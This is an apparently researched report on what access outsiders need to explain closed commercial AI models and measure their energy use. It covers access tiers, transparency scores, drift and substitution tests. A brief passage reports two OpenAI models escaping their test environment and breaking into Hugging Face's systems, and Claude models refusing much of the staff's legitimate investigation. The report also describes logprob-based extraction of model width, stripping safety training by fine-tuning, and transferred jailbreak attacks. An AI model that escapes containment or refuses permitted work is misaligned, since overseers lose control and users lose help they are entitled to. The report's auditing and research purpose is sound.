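# Closed commercial AI models: the research access needed to explain them and measure their efficiency

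## What is hidden in a commercial AI model, and why

Most people who use artificial intelligence use it as a service. They type into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or their own software sends a request to a company's programming interface (API). The model that produces the answer is a large neural network that the company trained to continue text. The company runs it on machines it owns or rents, and the model is called closed because outsiders cannot download it. An open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, has a trained network that anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run.

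Researchers mainly ask why closed commercial models give the answers they do, and how much energy, machine time and money each answer takes. If a model's weights are open, a researcher can examine the values inside the network and measure the power the machine uses. The provider of a closed model shows her the output text and the bill but withholds most other information.

### One request, step by step

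Suppose a tenant pastes a rental contract into a chat app and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The app precedes her message with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider about tone, forbidden subjects and available tools. It may also add earlier conversations or notes about her. The tenant doesn't see any of this added text. A developer who uses the API usually writes her own system prompt, but the provider can still add text that she never sees.

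Next, the service chooses a model. One product name can cover a large network for hard questions and a cheaper one for easy questions, and the service may switch to a substitute when its first choice is overloaded. The customer sees the product name and perhaps a model name, but often isn't told when the provider changes the model behind that name. Substitutes also affect published rankings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, come from deployed systems with fallbacks.

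Automated filters scan the request and often the answer. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. A user sees only a refusal and can rarely tell whether the filter or the model produced it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that outside testers cannot study a filter separately from the system around it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran into such safeguards in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into its systems. Its staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work on safety grounds, according to the think tank Brookings. The staff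 used an open model instead.

After a request passes the filters, software splits the text into tokens, which are short groups of letters. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded", which might become "en", "code" and "d". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The fixed multipliers in that arithmetic are called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same between requests. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each request.

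The network's final output is one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. Programmers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6.

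Anyone who holds the weights can also compute gradients, the rates at which an output changes when an input or an internal value changes slightly. For the tenant's question, gradients could show how sensitive the probability of "yes" is to each word of the contract. The tenant sees no weights, activations or gradients, though some APIs return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

A sampler then draws one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The tenant therefore reads one of many answers that the same question could have produced. An API customer also gets a count of input and output tokens, which the provider uses to calculate the bill. Neither the tenant nor the API customer normally learns which chips did the work, what numerical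 precision the provider stored the weights in (the quantization), how many requests the hardware processed together (the batch size), or how much electricity the answer took.

### Kinds of access

Researchers and auditors sort access by how much of this chain it opens.

| Access | What it allows | Example with the rental contract |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Ask the question a hundred times with one clause changed, and count the answers |
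| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal quantities | Read the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| White-box | Using weights, activations and gradients | Switch off one part of the network and see whether the answer changes |
| Outside-the-box information | Learning facts about training, data, deployment and internal tests | Find out whether the training data contained tenancy law |

Casper and colleagues took the first three terms from software testing and added the fourth. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets a researcher run any process on the model except copying its parameters. Every other technique they list for white-box access remains possible. Researchers can therefore have white-box access without the weights leaving the provider's machines, and safeguards can reduce the risk to the provider.

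Deeper access to the network does not by itself give an auditor outside-the-box information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that an auditor with white-box access can typically see the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data. It also argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because queries yield evidence about the particular system that people use and are easy to repeat. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they are not enough. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

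### Withheld facts and facts that are hard to understand

Outsiders lack some facts about a commercial model only because the provider has not published them. The provider knows how many parameters the model has, what the system prompt contains, what precision the weights are stored at and how much power its machines draw. It could publish these facts in a page of text.

Nobody at the company could write a similar page on why the model told the tenant "yes". The model computed the answer through billions of multiplications, and no single weight represents a rule of tenancy law. Dobriban observes that researchers can inspect the workings of an open-weight model but find the information hard to use because the networks are so complicated. Rigorous analysis so far covers individual components in isolation. Access to the weights makes this research possible, but most of it remains to be done.

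Measuring a commercial model's energy use depends mainly on disclosure, because an engineer can calculate it from the power readings, the machine time and the number of requests. Explaining the model's behaviour requires both disclosure and a method that works.

Even developers that publish a model's weights often withhold other information about it. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that full release is possible by training a model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, the data and the training code.

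### Why providers keep models closed

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The same is true of a competitor. Training a powerful model costs at least millions of dollars, and developers spend more money working out the data, architecture and training methods, which they keep as trade secrets. In the extreme case, someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for it, and the provider cannot take it back.

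Preventing misuse is the reason companies most often give in public for keeping models closed. A provider can filter requests to a closed model and close an abuser's account, but it can't filter requests to a model someone has downloaded, or take that model back. Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing the guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but has become far easier and more popular in recent months. In September 2026 Anthropic argued for this reason that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a major cyberattack risk. Defenders of open models reply that a large community can find and repair their flaws, as it does with the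 Linux operating system, and that closed models concentrate power in a few firms. Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells closed models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open ones, sells the chips that run them.

Some companies have also argued that outsiders do not need to look inside their models. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

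These reasons justify less secrecy than companies practise. The risks of theft and misuse are good grounds for keeping the weights on guarded machines, but not for withholding the energy that an average request uses, which would not help a criminal. Commercial secrecy is the only one of these reasons that applies to the energy figure, because a rival could use it to estimate the provider's costs and margins.

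Developers also worry that competitors will use their models' outputs to train rival models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model on the answers, which transfers some of the ability at a fraction of the cost. This is not in itself illegal, and developers routinely do it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. The two companies object to others using distillation to build competing models, which their terms restrict.

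The dispute makes research harder in practice, because a study that sends many thousands of systematic queries can look much like distillation to the provider.

### What outputs gave away

In 2024 two groups of researchers, one around Nicholas Carlini and one around Matthew Finlayson, showed that log-probabilities could reveal part of a closed model's design. Their method uses the last step of the network, which multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights to get a score for every token. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, those 4,000 numbers determine all 100,000 scores. When a researcher stacks the full lists of scores from many different prompts as rows of a matrix, the number of independent rows grows with each new prompt until it reaches 4,000, and then stops growing. That maximum is the width of the network, which helps narrow down its total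 size. Log-probabilities work almost as well as the raw scores because, for any one prompt, they differ from the scores by the same constant for every token.

APIs returned log-probabilities for only a handful of top tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could therefore raise a few tokens at a time into the top group, correct for the amount added, and repeat this until they had the log-probabilities of all tokens. With enough queries, the same approach also recovered the final layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates, but not the weights of earlier layers.

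Providers responded by restricting the use of the two features together, and several current services return no log-probabilities. These changes closed the leak, but they also removed the only grey-box access that ordinary customers had, which some used to measure a model's confidence.

Some providers also hide their models' written reasoning. Many current models produce a long working text before they answer, in which they try out approaches and check results. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the original. It cited user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival who wants to distil the model can train on a record of every step more effectively than on the answer alone. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it preferred not to train the text to look acceptable,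 and it did not want to show customers text that lacked this training. Other providers have since adopted summaries or hide the text completely.

Customers generally pay for these hidden tokens as output, so a researcher may know that an answer took 6,000 reasoning tokens but see only a 200-word summary of them. The count is useful for estimating energy use, but the summary is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour because it may leave out an important step.

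### How much companies disclose

The most systematic record of corporate disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group based at Stanford has published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. The indicators cover, among other things, the default system prompt, the availability of reasoning text, the quantization of the model that customers get, and the energy used in the final training run.

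The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team gathered public documents, which an AI agent also searched for. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest the results.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Some of the fall since 2024 comes from a harder test, in which 55 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. But companies also stopped disclosing some facts they had once published. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours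 of energy, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

Developers withhold much of the information that researchers on closed models need most. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at most three of the 34 points each for information about data, computing power and other resources. It gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight developers of closed models, but DeepSeek scored only 32 overall and Alibaba 26.

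A company can score high without disclosing what a researcher needs. Wan and colleagues measured whether companies disclose information. For facts held by a supplier, such as a cloud company's energy records, a developer could earn the point by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier. None of the 100 indicators covers the energy used per request. The nearest one covers the computation and time that a specified task takes on specified hardware. The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

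### How far open-weight models trail

Many researchers avoid this problem by studying open-weight models. How much capability they give up depends on the measure and the date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different years. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

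Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Rankings can change within weeks. On 1 September, Mozilla counted four closed models at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and four open ones directly below. Six weeks later, *Media Monitor* relayed MIT Technology Review's finding that the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed.

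All these comparisons leave out the unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true distance to the frontier is probably larger. They also compare only scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 can get the same score with quite different internal computations, on different hardware and at a different cost per answer, so a researcher who has explained one of them or measured its efficiency still has to show that the result holds for the other.

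## Deciding what access a research question needs

A researcher who wants to study a closed model should first write down the claim she hopes to make. To show that an assistant once invented a tenancy law, she needs only one saved transcript. To show that it invents one in 3% of its answers, she needs many transcripts from a model that stays the same while she collects them. To show that it does so because its training data contained little tenancy law, she needs information about that data, which transcripts don't contain.

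Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort claims this way in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They analyze what evidence can support, without running an experiment, and describe three problems with drawing general conclusions from a closed model.

### Three problems with closed models

Providers of closed models change the model behind a name and withdraw old versions. For example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Undisclosed details such as numerical precision and hardware can also affect the answers. With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep a copy and report the hardware she ran it on.

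The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a closed service produced a result. If a closed model multiplies two long numbers correctly, the network may have done the arithmetic or the service may have called a calculator. If one assistant gives more cautious legal advice than another, the cause may be the network, the system prompt or a filter.

The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns text, while many tests need the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test a model's grasp of the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If the model only returns a continuation, it might be "clothes", which doesn't show which of the two words is more probable. The researcher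 could ask the model which word makes more sense, but this also tests how well it answers questions. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models are better at answering questions, so many closed models could look more capable than they are.

### Which claims a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, suit few scientific purposes.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
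|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate what a model does | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
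| Explain the internal mechanism | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

An existence proof needs only outputs because it claims only that some system did a certain thing at least once. If a closed model writes a correct mathematical proof, the proof stays correct after the provider withdraws the model, regardless of which component found it. One transcript can likewise prove that an assistant is capable of a harmful behavior, such as inventing a statute, but it can't show how often the assistant does it.

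A claim about mechanism describes how the system produced the output, and different computations can produce the same output. One model may work out a sum while another recalls it from its training data. More transcripts can make one of these explanations less likely, but a researcher usually has to look inside the network to decide between them. To rule out recall, she may also need to search the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold.

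The table is strict about closed models partly because it covers claims about language models themselves. A consumer agency that wants to know how often a tenancy app gives wrong advice is studying the whole product, so it doesn't need to separate the network from the filters, as long as the product stays the same during the study. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research on how deployed systems affect people, where studying an open-weight substitute would answer a different question.

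The table also leaves out the options between a text-only service and a full download. A provider could keep the weights on its own machines but guarantee fixed versions, let researchers run the model without the surrounding components, and return full output probabilities. This would remove most of the obstacles to evaluation and comparison.

### What researchers wanted

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked at what access researchers used and what they lacked. They collected 66 AI safety papers. Thirty came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited papers in that first group. They recorded the access that each paper relied on, and then interviewed 12 researchers. They sort access by what a researcher does with the model:

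- Sampling means sending inputs and reading outputs, possibly with probabilities and control over the sampler.
- Fine-tuning means training the model further, for example on chosen examples.
- Inspecting means reading weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying means changing internal values, for example setting one component's output to zero while the model runs.

A fifth category, called "meta", covers training data, copies of the model saved during training, families of related models and facts about the design.

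None of the 25 interpretability papers, which study how networks work inside, relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used openly available models and two used both. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated what models do used only an API. Company researchers had internal access in 26 of their 37 papers, and academics had it in one of their 18.

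Seven interviewees, all at universities, said access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked basic information about the models. One author in the literature attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, but later learned that the model had not been trained that way. Interviewees also wanted to know whether a model had changed during a study.

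Based on these findings, Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research API with stable versions, information about each model, output scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning and families of related models. They left out reading and changing the models' internals, because the internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

The paper counts show what access researchers got, which may be less than their questions required. The sample also started from five organisations' own publications, so it probably overstates how common internal access was. Some of the complaints are out of date. In 2023, interviewees said that even the best open models struggled with tasks such as remembering what "x" stood for in a conversation. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so fewer projects need a closed model for its ability alone.

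The recommended minimum has changed less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends at least timely black-box access, preferably with control over settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and says that high-stakes questions may require access to internals or company records. It also reports that deeper access remains very limited.

### The case against audits that only send queries

Casper and colleagues go further than Bucknall and Trager and argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and outside-the-box information. Their main argument is that an auditor cannot test every input, so she can use queries to prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that it is absent. If she understood the computation, she could predict the model's behaviour on inputs she never tried. But nobody yet understands a large model that well, and Casper and colleagues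 call scaling up such analysis an open challenge.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, so its practical claims rest on other groups' results. Those results are strongest for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. A program with access to a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden output, instead of searching by trial and error. This advantage is well established for image models. The evidence is more mixed for language models, because researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with gradients from open-weight models, then tried them on the closed models without needing those models' gradients.

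Experiments also support the case for fine-tuning access. Several groups found that a small number of harmful training examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so a model that refuses every test query may still have dangerous abilities. To support access to data, the paper cites two audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material in widely used training sets, which earlier checks had missed.

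The argument for interpretability relies more on what the methods might do. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have good evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to her stated politics. But a capable model will almost certainly represent what a user has just told it, so the test would rarely give this result. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the information.

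Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how the value of access varies with the question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' access, number of queries and network size. One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the classifier's outputs was almost enough, because the gap is a difference between average outputs. More queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

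In another task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Auditors did better as they saw more of the internals. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of seeing internals came from the layer of activations nearest the output. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer worked slightly better than 3,000 without any internals.

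These results show that different audits can need different access, but the experiments took place in controlled settings. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, and the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

### Explanation and efficiency need different access

To explain an answer, a researcher studies how it depends on the input and the intermediate steps, so she needs control over sampling, or access to activations or gradients. The energy used to produce an answer also depends on how the provider runs its machines. Two companies could serve identical weights and use very different amounts of electricity, because one processes many requests together and the other leaves half its machines idle. The weights don't contain the batch size, how busy the machines are or how much capacity is spare. That information is in the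 provider's telemetry, its own readings of power, machine time and load.

The four questions below show the least access that can give a useful answer.

### Why the model gave one answer

Suppose an assistant told a tenant that her landlord is allowed to raise the rent, and she wants to know which part of the contract led to that answer. Black-box access is enough if the researcher can repeat the request, control the input and keep the model version fixed. The researcher sends the contract 100 times and gets "yes" 70 times, then deletes the inflation clause, sends it another 100 times and gets "yes" 20 times.

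The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the clause made "yes" more likely.

This explains the tenant's own answer only if the researcher has reproduced her request, including any text the app added. To explain a particular past answer, the researcher therefore also needs the provider's record of the full input, the settings and the model version, which is outside-the-box information.

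Deleting a clause from a contract and rerunning the model shows only the effect of that deletion. If the contract contains two inflation clauses, deleting either one may not change the answer, even though the model relies on both. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based on input changes often misidentify causes. Asking the model for its reasons is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the research they cite found that models' justifications tend not to match how the models reached their answers.

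### How reliable the model's confidence is

A model's confidence is reliable, or calibrated, if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures of calibration need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Black-box access is therefore enough to test the confidence a model states in words, provided the researcher has questions with known answers.

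To calculate expected calibration error, a common measure, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 200 tenancy questions. For 100 of them, its stated confidence is 90% and 70 answers are correct. For the other 100, its stated confidence is 60% and 60 answers are correct. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, all of it from the answers given with 90% confidence.

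The researcher can also ask each question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this multiplies the cost by the number of samples. Asking the model to state its confidence adds little cost, but the stated confidence tends to be too high.

A researcher studying the probabilities that the network assigns needs grey-box access. Michaelov and colleagues stress this for uses such as medical diagnosis, because a model that writes "80%" may not have given its answer a probability of 0.8. But a doctor who reads only the text needs to know whether answers the model labels "80%" are correct about 80% of the time, and black-box testing can show that.

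The log-probabilities a model assigns to an answer also depend on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open-weight models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the model's stated confidence or its token confidence. A researcher who uses log-probabilities from a closed model should therefore know the full text before the answer, including any hidden system prompt.

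### Which internal computation drives a behaviour

Suppose an AI assistant gives tenants more favourable answers than landlords, and a researcher suspects that one part of the network recognises tenants and shifts the answer. Black-box tests can establish the difference but cannot locate the part. Reading activations can show that a part responds to tenants, but later steps may not use that information. To test whether the part shifts the answer, she has to change its activations and see whether the difference shrinks.

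At minimum, the researcher needs permission to measure and modify activations at chosen points in a fixed version of the model, and to read the resulting outputs. She doesn't need a copy of the weights. Gradients can help her find likely parts faster, but the final test works without them. She may not even need to see the activations. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can switch off a component without knowing its original values, and can train a classifier on activations without viewing them. One of their interviewees thought some studies could work this way, while another objected that it would still reveal much of the model's architecture.

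If she also wants to know why the network developed this part, she needs outside-the-box information such as the training data and copies of the model saved during training.

### How much energy a request uses

Researchers can calculate a model's average electricity use per request if the provider discloses only the total electricity the model used and the number of requests it served in the same period. The provider needs to state what the electricity total covers, so that readers know whether it includes idle machines and cooling.

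A calculation with invented numbers shows why the weights cannot replace these totals. Suppose a machine draws 6 kilowatts while it processes a batch of 60 requests in ten seconds. It uses 60 kilojoules per batch, or 1 kilojoule (about 0.28 watt-hours) per request. At a quiet hour, the same machine might draw 5 kilowatts while it processes a batch of six requests. If the batch still takes ten seconds, each request uses about 2.3 watt-hours, about eight times as much, even though the weights and answers are the same.

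Idle time adds to both figures. If the machine idles for an hour at 2 kilowatts for every hour it spends on full batches, the 0.28 watt-hours become 0.37. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own machine can measure all this for her own setup, but she can't learn from that how full a commercial provider's batches are.

To estimate the energy used by one request, a researcher also needs its token counts, its processing time and the load on the machine while the request ran. A power meter measures the whole machine, so the provider must also explain how it divides the energy between requests in the same batch.

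## Checking which model is answering

If the provider had changed the model between the two batches of the rental-contract test, part of the 50-point difference could have come from that change, and the researcher couldn't have known this from the answers. She therefore needs evidence that the same system answered every request.

A provider can update, quantize or reroute a model without renaming it, and faults can also change the model's output. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. InfoQ (2025) describes two other faults from the same weeks. Misconfigured servers corrupted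 the output of three Claude models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. But a researcher who collected answers in those weeks could have measured the effects of the faults along with the model's normal behavior.

### The dispute over prime numbers

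Changes in a service's behaviour over time, known as model drift, drew wide attention in July 2023. The prime-number comparison mentioned earlier comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which used March and June snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. In the original test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

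In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, probably through fine-tuning, but that the test gave no evidence of lost capability.

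A revised version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The 84% seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version of GPT-4 mostly guessed, but the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version correctly classified such numbers as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

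Much of GPT-4's fall came from a change in how it responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The average response fell from 638 characters in the March version to about four in the June version. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

### A check that runs alongside the study

A researcher can't stop a provider from changing a model, but she can improve her chances of noticing.

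1. Request a dated snapshot where one exists, and save the version name, date and time with every answer.
2. Fix all the settings the service offers, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length, and keep the system prompt the same.
3. Before the study, send a few test prompts many times each and keep the answers as a reference.
4. Send the same test prompts at regular intervals during the study and compare the new answers with the reference.
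5. Decide in advance how large a difference counts as a change and how often a false alarm is acceptable.

She should also alternate the two versions of the contract instead of sending them in separate blocks. A change in the model that she fails to notice will then affect both versions about equally.

If a researcher runs a daily test for 30 days and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. To keep that chance at 5%, she can set the false-alarm rate for each test at 0.05/30, or about 0.17%.

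A researcher can't tell whether a model has changed just by checking whether its answers are identical, because the output varies even when nobody has changed the model. Deliberate random sampling is one cause. Other customers' requests in the same batch also slightly alter the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) turns this variation into a cheap test that needs only text output. At temperature zero, the sampler takes the highest-scoring token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens have nearly equal scores and the first token varies. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The method finds such prompts by trying random ones three times each. It then samples five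 of them 50 times for reference and three times at each later check.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence. If two words are exactly tied, three draws all give the same word with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Eight draws reduce this to 0.8%. Chauvin and colleagues combined several prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints (an endpoint is the address at which a provider serves one model) for 23 days and found eight changes. One was confirmed by the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't work on many closed models because the service hides their reasoning text, which includes the first word the model produces.

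Researchers can check a service that returns log-probabilities by requesting a single token of output. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the average log-probabilities in adjacent 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, so publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a stable service. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not answer. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It also doesn't work on most endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, because only 23% of them returned log-probabilities.

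### Testing for a substitute

All these checks compare an endpoint with its earlier behavior. They can't detect model substitution if the provider has secretly served a different model from the one it advertises since the start. To detect that, an auditor needs known results or answers from the genuine model.

The simplest approach is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using models they had quantized from 16 to 8 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at 16 bits and 77.84% at 8 bits. Repeated runs of each version varied by about 0.14 points, so the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.2 points, and a gap of 0.33 could easily be chance. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. A dishonest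 provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Other simple checks did no better. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish the text of full-precision and 8-bit models were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Models asked to identify themselves could usually give their family and developer but not their size or precision. Even with random sampling turned off, commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy, so an auditor can't treat a mismatch as proof of substitution.

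*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that compares whole distributions of answers. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the model on her own machine. She sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the commercial service and runs it 100 times on her copy. For every answer, she looks up each token's rank in her copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that rank and averages the logarithms over the answer. This average is the answer's score, and it is low if the wording is likely under her copy.

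She then finds the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores for the same prompt, as a number r between 0 and 1. If both models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. With n prompts and the values of r in ascending order, she computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

which grows as the values depart from an even spread. She raises an alarm if the same model would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

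Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a quantized model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

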